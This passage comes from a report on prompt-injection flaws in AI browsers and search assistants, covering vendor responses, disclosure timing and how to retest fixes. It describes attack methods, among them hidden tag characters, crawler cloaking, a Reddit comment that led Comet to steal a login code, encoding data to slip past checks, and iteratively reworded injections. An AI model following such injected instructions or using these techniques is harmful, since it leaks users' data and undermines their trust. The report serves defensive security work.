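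LayerX tried this on five browsers and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, using a test file in place of real credentials. It reports that all six failed to recognise the final step as a breach of their safeguards, but does not say how many attempts it made with each. The user had to open the page and ask the assistant to play.

| Vendor | Product | Reported | Outcome, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|---|
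| OpenAI | ChatGPT Atlas | October 30, 2025 | Fixed |
| Perplexity | Comet | October 20, 2025 | Closed or ignored |
| Fellou | Fellou | October 30, 2025 | No response |
| Genspark | Genspark Browser | October 30, 2025 | No response |
| Sigmabrowser | Sigma Browser | October 30, 2025 | No response |
| Anthropic | Claude extension for Chrome | January 26, 2026 | Patch failed |

Several outlets repeated these outcomes, but their agreement isn't independent confirmation. SecurityWeek and Android Authority attribute the outcomes to LayerX, and Malwarebytes, a security company, relies on LayerX's report. Malwarebytes says that LayerX told all six vendors in October 2025, but LayerX's own dates show that it told Anthropic about three months after the others.

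The claim that OpenAI fixed the problem is credible because LayerX, which sells browser security, has little to gain from making it. The post on LayerX's website, *New BioShocking attack manipulates AI browser into data theft* (Noa, 2026), appears alongside advertising for the company's products. But LayerX doesn't say what OpenAI changed. In December 2025, OpenAI announced a security update for Atlas that included a retrained model, and said its own internal testing had prompted the update. OpenAI may have blocked LayerX's game specifically, or the game may have stopped working because of a broader improvement.

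The claim about Perplexity is harder to assess because the words "closed" and "ignored" leave it unclear whether anyone looked at the report, and Perplexity's reasons aren't public. When LayerX complained about the handling of an earlier, unrelated report, a Perplexity spokesperson told TIME that the report had been poorly worded and that LayerX hadn't answered requests for clarification. Perplexity said it later found that flaw independently and patched it. A closed report therefore doesn't prove that the vendor accepted the risk or that the product is still vulnerable.

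Anthropic's attempt at a patch shows that it considered the finding worth fixing. The other three vendors' silence could have many explanations, ranging from a deliberate decision to an unread report.

### The vendors' case for declining

Google made a better argument in its reply than most reporters acknowledged. Hidden text in a calendar entry works only if someone asks Gemini about the event, believes the false details, and then clicks the link or replies to the impostor. Blocking invisible characters would not stop an attacker from lying in visible text, as scammers did long before AI assistants existed. The BioShocking victim also has to act, by telling an assistant with access to work accounts to play a stranger's game.

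Vendors can also argue that blocking individual wordings is an endless task. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, because attackers can rephrase an instruction in infinitely many ways. For example, an attacker could replace LayerX's puzzle with a play, a dream or a training exercise.

Even a well-known phrase doesn't affect all models the same way. Graves compared a plain hidden instruction with one that also told the model to ignore all previous instructions. The second version worked less often on Claude Opus 4 (24%, compared with 32% for the plain one) and GPT-5.2 (6% versus 12%), perhaps because their makers had trained them to resist it. But it worked more often on Claude Sonnet 4 (60% versus 44%).

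Blocking one wording of an attack leaves the underlying flaw in place. Writing a filter for one puzzle also takes engineers' time away from limits that would stop many attacks, and users may wrongly conclude the vendor has solved the problem.

### The testers' case for a fix

Testers can reply that users aren't careless when they ask an assistant to read a calendar, since that is what the assistant is for. Victims of ordinary social engineering see the message and can judge it, but with invisible text the attacker manipulates the model, and the victim gets the result from an assistant that Google presents as trustworthy.

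Google's own researchers describe the problem similarly. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) write that instructions in untrusted data can make the model deviate from what the user expects and mishandle the user's data.

The results for ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude suggest that resistance is possible. Graves notes that a researcher used the same characters to extract personal information from Copilot in 2024, but Copilot resisted them in FireTail's test a year later. However, the press accounts don't say how many times FireTail tried each product, and it isn't clear how the three resisted. Infopackets says they cleaned the input. But when Graves gave Claude Opus 4 a code tool and an explanation through Anthropic's developer interface, it decoded tag characters every time, so the characters had reached the model. In FireTail's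 test, Claude may have ignored the text without Anthropic removing it. Either approach protects users, but only removal would be simple for Google to copy.

The testers' most persuasive point is that when a vendor declines to fix a weakness, its customers have to protect themselves. FireTail's chief executive, Jeremy Snider, advised organisations to consider turning off Gemini's automatic access to Gmail and Google Calendar. That would protect them, but they would lose a feature they may be paying for, and only people who had read about the dispute would know to do it. Snider also argued that removing one means of social engineering does make users safer, contrary to what Google told FireTail.

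### Whether a general fix exists

The vendors have the stronger argument on this question. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". David C had reached much the same view two weeks earlier for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which, unlike OpenAI, has no commercial interest in lowering expectations.

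Newer statements are no more hopeful. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for Google's AI security team that indirect prompt injection isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". In August 2026, Ars Technica compared vendors' safeguards to a guardrail on a dangerous bend where engineers should have banked the road.

Limiting the damage is more realistic. David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's, a rule Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista arrived at in an online discussion. Under this rule, an assistant reading LayerX's puzzle would have only a stranger's access, so it couldn't open the user's GitHub account. The rule wouldn't stop Gemini from naming the wrong organiser or a search product from recommending the wrong kettle, because those harms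 come from the answer itself.

The pessimists would be wrong if someone built a model with a separate channel for instructions and it withstood independent attackers who knew the design and could keep adapting. More failed designs would strengthen the case for a permanent limit but couldn't prove it. The current lack of a general fix doesn't justify refusing a narrow repair, though it is a good reason not to promise complete protection.

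### Whether partial fixes reduce harm

Hidden characters are unusually easy to block. Tag characters form a short, fixed list, so a program can delete them before the model receives the text, and rewording the hidden message won't get it past the filter. Graves recommends this but warns against deleting every invisible character, since some Indian scripts and combined emoji need them. A filter aimed at the patterns attackers use should do little damage to legitimate text.

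Google already uses narrow fixes of this kind. Gavish describes "point fixes", such as blocking text that matches a pattern, which Google can deploy faster than it can retrain a model. He doesn't mention invisible characters, but since Google accepts that narrow fixes can help, it should explain why one wouldn't help here.

A follow-up test in FireTail's *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) gives Google some support. The test hid text in a different way, inside an emoji. Gemini followed the hidden instructions, as did Grok on a second attempt, while ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's assistant did not. FireTail calls such threats "whack-a-mole" and offers its own monitoring product as the answer. But the researchers had to tell Gemini how to read the hidden text first, which makes the attack much harder to use on an unsuspecting victim. Blocking one method reduces the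 risk if it forces attackers to use a less effective one.

Defences that depend on recognising an attack's wording have less evidence behind them. According to LayerX, Anthropic's patch failed. OpenAI trained a model to invent attacks on Atlas. The model came up with an email that made Atlas send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. After the December 2025 update, Atlas detected that attempt and warned the user. But BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that OpenAI declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks.

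Gavish says that training has reduced the success rate against Gemini, but he gives no figures either. Google presumably has them, since he explains that it runs simulated attacks with and without each defence. Publishing them would largely settle the question, provided they covered the methods attackers could switch to as well as the one blocked. If a filter stopped every invisible instruction but attackers succeeded just as often with visible ones, Google's reply to FireTail would be right.

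Testers checking for BioShocking should write new games that neither LayerX nor OpenAI has used. If Atlas resists only the original puzzle, OpenAI has blocked little more than the demonstration. LayerX also recommends that an assistant ask the user before reading data from a logged-in account. That should work whatever the game's story is, as long as users read the question before agreeing.

### Whether the victim could have noticed

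Nobody could reasonably have noticed the hidden characters, since selecting them normally reveals nothing. TechRadar wrongly describes the attack as tiny white text on a white background, which a reader can reveal by selecting it. Nathaniel Mott of Tom's Hardware doubts that people would look even for white-text prompts in an email they couldn't be bothered to read. A careful user could check Gemini's answer against the calendar entry, but that would remove most of the reason for asking Gemini.

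Google said in 2025 that when its defences catch malicious instructions in a file, Gemini shows the user a notice with a link to more information. Users get no notice about attacks the defences miss, and presumably none about attacks Google has decided not to block.

The BioShocking victim had a better chance of noticing the attack, since someone watching the screen might have seen the assistant leave the puzzle and open a work account. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI offers a "Watch Mode" to keep users aware of what the assistant does on sensitive sites, and a logged-out mode that gives the assistant no access to their accounts. But people use these assistants so that they don't have to watch, and they have no reason to expect a number puzzle to lead to their employer's code. OpenAI also advises users to give specific tasks instead of broad ones, but playing one game is already a specific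 task.

An experiment could show whether people using AI browsers would stop an attack in time. Researchers would give participants an assistant and an ordinary task, plant a harmless version of the attack, and count how many stopped the assistant in time. The participants couldn't know beforehand that the study was about security, so the researchers would have to explain it afterwards. If most people stopped the assistant, the vendors' argument that the user must still act would be much stronger.

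Overall, the evidence favours FireTail over Google, because a simple filter would close this route and users can't protect themselves from something they can't see. In the BioShocking case, the vendors could limit what an assistant may do with logged-in accounts while it reads a stranger's page, though they would be right that blocking one puzzle achieves little.

### What a vendor should publish when it accepts a risk

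A vendor may still have good reasons to leave a weakness unfixed. If it leaves one unfixed, it should tell its users, because most of them have so far had to rely on the tester's account of it.

A vendor rejecting a report should first give its reason, precisely enough for others to check. "Social engineering" is only a category, which is too broad to check. If Google had written that it tried a filter and calendar scams succeeded just as often, FireTail could have repeated the experiment.

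It should then say who is exposed, by product and setting. For hidden characters, that would mean stating whether the weakness affects all Gemini users or only those who have connected Gmail and Calendar. Google could also say whether AI Overviews and AI Mode remove these characters from web pages, which outsiders can find out only by testing.

Users also need to know what they can do. OpenAI's December post is a good model because it admits that the problem is unsolved and recommends using logged-out mode and reading confirmation requests carefully. If users can do nothing, the vendor should say so and should probably reconsider its decision.

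Finally, the vendor should give a date for reviewing the decision and name the changes that would prompt an earlier review. New models and features can make an unchanged weakness more serious. A weakness in Gemini that mattered little in early 2024 became serious when a more capable model arrived. BGR points out that Google might add shopping to Gemini, and a hidden recommendation could then cost users money more directly.

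Vendors may object that such a notice would help attackers. This objection is weak once the tester has published the findings, and a vendor can name the affected products without printing an example of the attack. The volume of reports is a bigger problem, since no company could write a notice for every minor jailbreak, such as one that produces a rude joke. A vendor could limit notices to cases where a tester has shown harm to someone else.

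Employers especially need this information. David C writes that the people responsible for an organisation's risks must know that prompt injection will remain one of them, and that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use of a language model. A company deciding whether to connect Gemini to its staff's calendars can't judge whether it can tolerate that risk if Google has explained its decision only in a reply to FireTail.

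## Writing the report and deciding when to publish

FireTail published its findings after Google declined to act on them. Many testers never get such a clear answer, because the vendor acknowledges the report and then says little more. They have to decide how long to wait before publishing, but first they need to write a report that a busy reviewer can use.

### What a usable report contains

A usable report starts with the threat model, so the reviewer knows who the attacker and victim are and what harm follows. It also gives the product, the test dates, the number of attempts and successes, full transcripts, a likely cause and a proposed fix.

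Here are two summaries of the same finding, in an invented product called ExampleSearch. The first is weak:

> Critical prompt injection in ExampleSearch! Your AI obeys any web page and leaks private data. Hackers could rob millions of users. See the attached video and confirm my reward.

The second is much stronger:

> A web page can make ExampleSearch send a signed-in user's home address to the page's owner. The user only has to ask a question that leads the product to the page. We tested the consumer website from Dublin on September 14–18, 2026, using five test accounts with invented addresses in their saved memories. The address reached our server in 18 of 50 attempts, each in a new conversation, and in none of 50 attempts with a harmless version of the page. The address arrived inside image requests, so we think a page can choose which images an answer loads. Loading images only from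 approved sites should prevent this kind of leak. We attach all 100 transcripts, the server log and both versions of the page.

The weak summary might be entirely true, but a reviewer can't tell from it what leaked or who received it. The tester may have seen only their own city on their own screen. A reviewer who has the strong summary and fails three times to reproduce the attack knows not to reject the report yet, since three failures in a row would happen about a quarter of the time even if the report is correct.

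The strong summary also separates what the testers saw from what they inferred. They saw image requests containing the address. Their explanation is a guess, since they can't inspect the system. If it is wrong, the engineers can still work from the server log. The proposed fix is specific enough for a team to take on, unlike "make the model ignore hostile pages."

Testers who find several flaws should usually report them separately, because the vendor may fix one and leave another. Tenable, for example, issued one advisory about planting memories in ChatGPT (TRA-2025-11) and another about steering its search results (TRA-2025-12).

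### Tenable's report on ChatGPT search

Tenable's *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (TRA-2025-12) describes how a website could manipulate ChatGPT's answers. At the time, ChatGPT found pages through Bing, so an attacker could build a site tailored to a particular search, get Bing to index it and raise its ranking with search engine optimisation. ChatGPT would then read the instructions on the site and change its answer.

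Tenable also used cloaking to hide the instructions from Bing. OpenAI's crawler sent identifying details with its requests, so Tenable's site could recognise the crawler and show the instructions only to it. Cloaking makes the written report especially important, because a reviewer who opened the site in a browser would see nothing wrong.

Tenable rated the flaw as medium risk. Its log records the following exchanges with OpenAI:

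| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 23, 2024 | Tenable asks for a security contact, and an automatic reply refers it to the bounty platform Bugcrowd |
| December 30 | Tenable sends the full report by email, having learned which address to use while reporting another flaw |
| January 3, 2025 | OpenAI adds another person to the conversation |
| January 12–13 | Tenable asks for an update; OpenAI acknowledges the report and says it is looking into it |
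| January 26–27 | Tenable asks again; OpenAI says it will check with the relevant teams |
| February 9 and 23 | Tenable asks twice more, and the log shows no reply until March |
| March 7 | OpenAI says it will check with the relevant team |
| March 16 | Tenable asks for the fifth time |
| March 24 | Tenable publishes the advisory, 84 days after sending the full report |

Tenable wrote in the advisory that "a solution has yet to be deployed". The log has no record of OpenAI disputing the finding, agreeing to fix it or accepting the risk, so Tenable couldn't tell its readers whether a fix was on the way. The log is only Tenable's account, and OpenAI may have been working on the problem without saying so.

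Tenable doesn't explain why it chose March 24. This may be because a 90-day period starting with its first request for a contact would have ended the day before, a Sunday. Part of the finding was already public, because the *Guardian* had published its own test of hidden text in ChatGPT search on December 24, a day after Tenable first wrote to OpenAI. The advisory acknowledges that article. Waiting longer would mainly have kept the method of recognising OpenAI's crawler secret.

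The public advisory omits details a reviewer would want, such as the success rate, the number of attempts and a transcript, although the private report may have included them. It also doesn't propose a fix. OpenAI could, for example, fetch some pages a second time without identifying its crawler and compare the two versions, though website owners who rely on that identification to block OpenAI might object.

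The evidence on what OpenAI did next is indirect. Tenable later demonstrated the search route on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so the basic attack still worked at least four months after the advisory. The demonstration doesn't show whether OpenAI had stopped sites from singling out its crawler.

### How long to wait

A tester who sets a fixed deadline tells the vendor at the start when the findings will be published, whether or not a fix is ready. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), which advises researchers who study attacks on language technology, recommends contacting the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication. A deadline gives a slow vendor a reason to act and saves the tester from repeatedly deciding whether to keep waiting.

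However, a fixed deadline gives vendors the same amount of time for easy and hard fixes. A vendor may need only days to stop answers from loading a stranger's images, while retraining a model could take months. It seems reasonable to give more time to a vendor that explains what it is doing and names a date, but not to one that keeps promising to check with the relevant team.

Private reports without a deadline often achieve little. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), a study of services that leaked personal data through links in text messages, lists 132 domains whose operators never responded to the researchers' reports and 27 whose operators the researchers couldn't reach. For *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026), researchers looked for security problems at 129 organisations and sent private reports covering 40 of them. Eight months later, about half of the most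 serious problems were gone, but organisations that had received a report had fixed them at the same rate as those that hadn't.

These studies are a good reason not to assume that a vendor will act just because someone has reported a problem. But they didn't involve AI search or test whether a deadline would have worked better, and a shipping company probably has fewer security staff than Google.

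The vendor's rules can restrict when a tester publishes. Google pays only testers who give it time to fix the flaw before they publish, and it asks for reasonable notice without specifying a number of days. In 2024 it summed up its position as "we buy bugs, not silence". It says it doesn't try to control which issues testers disclose, and that its staff regularly comment on drafts that testers share.

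OpenAI's safe harbour is stricter, because testers need the company's permission to publish. If OpenAI misses its 90-day target for giving permission, a tester who publishes anyway may lose the protection. This is a weakness in the policy, since testers most need a deadline when their reports have stalled.

### Publishing early or holding back details

A tester who discovers that criminals are already using the attack should warn people sooner. Secrecy no longer keeps the method from those criminals, and it leaves potential victims unaware of the danger. The tester can send the vendor the hostile page's URL, allow a few days instead of 90, and then publish advice on avoiding the attack without quoting it. For the leak in ExampleSearch, the tester could advise users to delete their address from the product's memory.

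Other people may already know about a flaw, even if the tester sees no signs of an attack. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) showed how to extract some of the hidden parameters of commercial models, and another team found the same vulnerability at about the same time. The paper argues that criminals are also likely to discover attacks that are simple to identify. Many prompt injections fit that description, because a patient person can write one in ordinary language.

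If no complete fix is possible, waiting for one would mean never publishing. The tester can instead publish the attack's conditions, success rate and consequences while withholding the text that makes it work. For example, *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language model systems, includes the test procedure, scoring rules and edited prompts, but makes the full transcripts available only to affected providers and peer reviewers, in confidence.

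The study also offers reviewers a cryptographic commitment, a digital fingerprint calculated from the private files. Anyone who later receives the files can recalculate the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has altered them. This would help in a dispute over whether a tester changed the evidence after the vendor challenged it, but it can't show that the original evidence was genuine.

Withholding the attack text can make defenders' work harder. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* recommends releasing working code when appropriate, because attackers will make time to recreate an attack but defenders may not. That argument is stronger for attacks that take weeks to engineer. With a prompt injection, the text may be the whole attack, and anyone can paste it into a web page. For an unfixed flaw in a consumer product, it is usually better to give the text only to the vendor and a few independent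 researchers who can confirm the result.

### When one flaw affects many vendors

A weakness in how language models read text can affect several search products. The tester then has to find a contact at each company and choose one publication date for all of them.

*Talking Trojan* (Boucher and Anderson, 2022) describes an early attempt at reporting. Boucher and Anderson told several companies that their commercial language systems were vulnerable to an invisible change in the text, a trick closely related to the hidden characters FireTail later used on Gemini. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), Boucher and Anderson got little response, and most of the model providers didn't fix the flaw at the time.

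A larger attempt had better results. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a way to infer the subject of an encrypted chatbot conversation from the size and timing of its network traffic. The researchers began notifying 28 model providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI addressed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Others declined to make changes or never replied, despite several reminders. The researchers published in November, when they thought the vendors willing to act had had enough time.

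By contrast, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* was published only after all the affected products had protections. Companies whose products might be affected but couldn't be tested precisely received advance copies. Waiting for all the protections keeps every user safer, but it works only if every vendor cooperates. If *Whisper Leak* had followed the same rule, any one of the silent companies could have delayed publication indefinitely.

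A common publication date still leaves customers of the slowest vendors exposed. Testers can reduce this risk by notifying every vendor on the same day, because one vendor's visible fix may reveal the flaw to people who will try to exploit it in other products. LayerX didn't do this with BioShocking, which it reported to Anthropic months after the other vendors.

Testers may also be unsure which company should receive the report. Perplexity, for example, has offered models from several developers. If an attack works with only one of those models, the model's developer probably needs to know. If it works with all of them, Perplexity's own search system or instructions may be the cause. The tester should send the comparison to both companies, since an outsider can't be certain of the cause.

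Piao and colleagues found that 48% of the model providers they studied had a disclosure programme covering AI, compared with 17% of other AI vendors. The company whose name is on a product may therefore have no suitable place for a tester to send a report. The researchers recommend that such companies either forward reports to the model provider or say which models they use and direct testers to the provider's policy.

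*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues, calls for standardised reports, legal protection for testers and a way to relay reports along the supply chain. A standard format would have saved the *Whisper Leak* researchers some work, and a relay could alert companies that a tester doesn't know are affected. Neither would make a company fix the flaw. A relay would give more people access to the details before publication, so it would need rules about who receives the working attack.

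### CVE numbers and legal duties

CVE numbers are public identifiers for software flaws. They let a tester, a vendor and a customer be sure they are discussing the same problem. Organisations authorised by the CVE programme assign the numbers, and many large vendors do so for their own products.

The CVE system is most useful for software that customers install, because they can look up a number and check whether they have the right update. ChatGPT users have nothing to install, and OpenAI can change the product without announcing it. Online AI products can still receive CVE numbers. Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker extract data through Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email. But Tenable's advisory on ChatGPT search lists only Tenable's own reference number.

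A number is much easier to get when the vendor agrees that the finding is a vulnerability. A steered kettle recommendation will probably never get one if the vendor treats it as a content problem. Testers should therefore give their report a stable title and date so that others can refer to it.

A CVE number doesn't oblige anyone to reply to the tester, but the vendor may have promised to. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the disclosure policies that mention AI give a concrete timeline for responding. The promises they found across the industry range from "within 90 days" to "as soon as possible". A tester can quote such a promise when asking for an update, though the vendor may face no penalty for breaking it.

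The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers, from September 11, 2026, to notify authorities of vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Its broader requirements, including a policy for coordinated disclosure, start in December 2027. The reporting duty doesn't entitle a tester to an answer, and it would not cover a flaw that only the tester has used. The Act applies to products with digital elements, so a search service that people use only through a website may fall outside it.

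### Reports written by AI

Even a vendor that wants to answer every report may not be able to keep up. Help Net Security reported that Google paused part of its open-source bounty programme in October 2026 because of a "significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid". The programme covers software that Google releases for others to use, such as the programming language Go.

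Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, writes that Google warned of a "massive surge" in AI-generated reports in March. Some contained invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw, and others identified real coding mistakes in parts of a program that never run. Google began demanding stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for some minor flaws, but seven months later it paused that part of the programme.

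The pause doesn't apply to reports about the software supply chain or to reports that Google had already received. It will last until the end of the year according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026), but until at least the first quarter of 2027 according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026). In its statement, Google promises only an update in that quarter and encourages people to submit to its other bounty programmes. This could send more poor reports to the staff who review findings about AI Overviews and AI Mode.

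The problem also affects Bugcrowd, the platform OpenAI's automatic reply referred Tenable to. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says Bugcrowd's submissions more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and that most were false alarms or low-quality AI findings. Even a few reports can overwhelm a small team. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received seven AI-generated reports within 16 hours, according to ITPro, and closed their bounty programme in January.

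Genuine reports can get lost as a result, even when they contain good evidence. *The Tragedy of Convenience* reports that one provider said it was "overwhelmed with the volume of scam bug reports" and had assumed the researchers' report was another. Yet each of their emails included detailed steps for reproducing the problem, along with a video or relevant data.

Vendors can't solve this by rejecting all AI-assisted reports, because such a rule would exclude real discoveries and be hard to enforce. Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in March 2026 and 966 in September, an increase that TechRadar attributes to AI tools. At least one vendor in the survey by Piao and colleagues instead requires testers to disclose their use of AI, which seems fairer but depends on their honesty.

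Reports about AI search are especially easy to fabricate, because a language model can write a convincing transcript of an attack that never happened. A server log is better evidence, but a model can write a fake one too. Vendors could ask the tester to repeat the attack at an agreed time, using a new marker the vendor chooses, and then look for the marker in their own records. A genuine tester could do this in minutes if the attack is reliable, and the vendor would get another example to investigate.

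## Fixes, retests and what they leave open

When a vendor announces a fix, the tester who reported the flaw is often the only outsider who can check it. Repeating the original attack once proves little, and what else the tester should try depends on what the vendor changed.

### What a vendor can change

A vendor can retrain the model on examples of attacks, as OpenAI did for its Atlas browser, so that it learns to ignore instructions in web pages. This may also help against unreported attacks, but it only makes attacks less likely to succeed. Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledged that, even with such training, "no model is completely immune". A vendor can also go back to an earlier version of the model that lacks the flaw. Users then lose the newer version's improvements, and the flaw may return in the next version.

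A hostile page can't affect the answer if a filter removes it before the model reads it, but filters can miss hostile pages and will sometimes remove honest ones. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Perplexity and two universities, measured both kinds of error by testing detectors on 9,175 web pages containing injections and on copies of the same pages without them. GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model with the best overall scores, wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages. A small detector that the researchers trained for the task wrongly flagged 1% to 7%, depending on the page's format, but it had the advantage of being trained on pages from the same collection.

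Even a 7% error rate is high for a search product. If it reads ten honest pages per question and the errors are independent, about half of all questions would lose at least one honest page. However, the paper also gives a good reason to use a separate filter. In 74% of cases where a model followed an injection, the same model identified it as an attack when asked only to classify the page.

A third option is to restrict what the model can do, for example by blocking links or asking the user to confirm an action. Blocking a route for data works no matter how the attacker words the instructions, but it leaves other routes open and doesn't stop a false answer. Confirmation works only if users read and understand the request. Tenable (2026) reports that Google fixed a flaw in its cloud service by no longer running certain database queries automatically and asking users to check them first. For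 another cloud flaw, Tenable (2026) lists a warning in the interface as the entire solution.

Engineers can also change the ordinary software around the model, such as the code that opens links or stores memories. This can block one route of attack completely, but the model remains just as likely to follow hostile text that reaches it another way.

### The ChatGPT link that needed a second fix

OpenAI chose to fix the flaw described in Tenable's advisory TRA-2025-22 with a software change. The flaw let a link submit a stranger's prompt to ChatGPT as soon as the page opened. The link could also set the model and turn on web search.

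Tenable reported the flaw on April 15, 2025. A week later, OpenAI had released a fix to 1% of users, and by April 30 to everyone. On May 6, Tenable found the problem was still there. OpenAI asked for ideas and Tenable suggested some, but OpenAI didn't describe its final fix until July 11, three days before Tenable planned to publish.

The final fix uses Sec-Fetch-Site, a label that browsers attach to a request to show whether it came from the same website or from elsewhere. ChatGPT can therefore treat a link on another website differently from one on its own. OpenAI also improved its safety check on links.

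Tenable recorded no retest of this version. Even if it works perfectly, it only stops the automatic submission. It doesn't protect a user who pastes a stranger's prompt into ChatGPT, and it doesn't address the planted memories that Tenable reported separately.

The gradual release is also a reason to retest from several accounts. For eight days, a tester whose only account was among the first 1% could have been using different software from almost everyone else.

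### Google's repairs to Gemini

Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes three flaws in Google's Gemini products. One of them, TRA-2025-23, let a website plant searches in a visitor's Google history. Google repaired each flaw differently.

One weakness was in Gemini Cloud Assist, which helps engineers understand the logs of their company's cloud services. An attacker could send a request that left instructions in a log, and Gemini might then include a phishing link in its summary. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), Google stopped displaying clickable links in these summaries. This makes the trick less convincing, but the planted text could presumably still appear, and an engineer could copy the address by hand.

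In Tenable's demonstration of the search history attack, the planted searches contained instructions for Gemini to answer a greeting with a link containing the user's saved information. If the user clicked the link, the attacker received that information. Google rolled back the model that had followed the instructions. It said it was continuing to strengthen the personalisation feature and that its other defences against prompt injection provided further protection. Google doesn't claim to have removed the planted searches. If they are still in a victim's history, a later model with access to that history might follow them.

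Tenable's remaining finding was that Gemini's browsing tool could send saved information to an attacker as part of a web address. Google had already restricted images and links in Gemini's answers because attackers could use them to leak data, but those restrictions didn't cover the browsing tool. Google then changed the tool to stop indirect prompt injections from leaking data this way. Of the three repairs, this is the only one for which Tenable logged a successful retest.

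### The Comet fix that failed

In July 2025, Artem Chaikin of Brave tested Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Brave makes a competing browser and was developing a similar assistant, so it had a commercial interest in the result. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an attack that began with a Reddit comment containing instructions hidden by a spoiler tag. When the user asked Comet to summarise the page, it found the user's email address, requested a one-time login code from Perplexity and read the code in the user's Gmail. It then posted both in a reply to the comment, so the attacker could take over the user's Perplexity account.

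Brave reported the flaw on July 25, and Perplexity had a first fix in place by July 27. A retest the next day showed that the fix was incomplete. On August 13, Brave tested again and concluded that the vulnerability appeared to be patched. It published the details on August 20, but later added that further testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated "the kind of attack described here". Brave reported the problem again.

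Chaikin and Sahib record only one reply from Perplexity, which acknowledged the flaw on July 27, and they don't say what the company changed. Perplexity may have blocked the attack that Brave reported but left Comet open to similar ones.

Outside testers had already helped Perplexity with this problem. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an audit in which the security firm got Comet to send the contents of a user's Gmail account to an attacker. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the work had helped the company close these gaps before launch. Brave's attack also reached Gmail, but with different instructions.

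On October 1, 2025, Brave reported another prompt injection vulnerability in Comet. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, hid instructions in an image as faint blue text on a yellow background. When a user took a screenshot and asked about it, Comet extracted the text and followed it. A filter that checked only the text of web pages would have missed these instructions. Brave published the finding on October 21 without reporting a fix.

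### How to retest a fix

Suppose the makers of ExampleSearch say they have fixed the leak of home addresses described earlier, which worked in 18 of 50 attempts. The tester should retest it in four steps:

1. **Repeat the original attack.** Use the same page, question and type of account as before. If nothing had changed, seven failures in a row would happen only about 4% of the time (0.64^7). But if the attack had worked in only 2% of attempts, the tester would need 149 failures for similarly strong evidence. Also check that ExampleSearch still retrieves the page, in case the vendor has only removed it from the index.
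2. **Try the same aim in other words.** The aim is still to get the address to the tester's server. Change the wording of the instructions, their language or their position on the page, and decide in advance how many versions to try.
3. **Check related features.** If the vendor blocked images from unknown sites, test links and the tool that opens pages. Repeat the test in the phone app, since Grok's 2024 image leak affected its iPhone app but not its website.
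4. **Repeat after a model update.** Keep the pages and questions so that the test is quick to run again. A fix that depends on the model's training may disappear when the vendor replaces the model, while a block on unknown images should remain.

These tests need permission too, and the tester should still use only invented data. A variation that succeeds may count as a new finding. The Hacker News' *Google Adds Layered Defenses to Chrome* (2025) reports that Google offers up to $20,000 for breaches of the security boundaries around Chrome's AI features, including attacks that get past an existing defence.

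### Why a blocked example can mislead

A quick fix may block only the text the tester reported. The original attack then fails every time, so the product passes the first step of the retest. It can still fail the second step, because a reworded instruction doesn't match the filter.

Attackers can also disguise the stolen data. *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an account of a test in which researchers had Comet encode a user's data before sending it. This got the data past Perplexity's checks.

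Chen and colleagues measured how much attackers gain by revising their injected instructions. They ran 1,024 tasks against seven models acting as browsing agents, with injections taken mostly from real websites. The injections in their original wording succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the model. The researchers then had other models study each failure and revise the injection, with up to 64 attempts per task. Attacks eventually succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against the other five models.

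Some of this increase may come from trying more often. An attack that works 2% of the time has about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 independent attempts, so repetition alone could explain the result for Claude. But it can't explain the result for Kimi K2. The original injections worked on 0.6% of tasks against that model, and the revised ones worked on 95%. At 0.6%, repeating the original injections 64 times would probably succeed on at most about a third of the tasks.

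The results also depended on the attacker's goal. Against GPT-5.5, attacks that only had to change the answer eventually succeeded on 81% of tasks, compared with 29% for those that had to change something in an application. This is a problem for AI search, where a dishonest seller only needs to change the answer.

A vendor can therefore truthfully say that a reported attack no longer works, even though users are still exposed to similar ones. Testers should report the results of the first two steps separately, so readers can tell whether the vendor blocked one example or made the attack harder in general.

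### How long the fixes took

The time from report to fix depends on which fix you count:

| Flaw | Reported in 2025 | Days to the first fix | Days to the last recorded fix | Retests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
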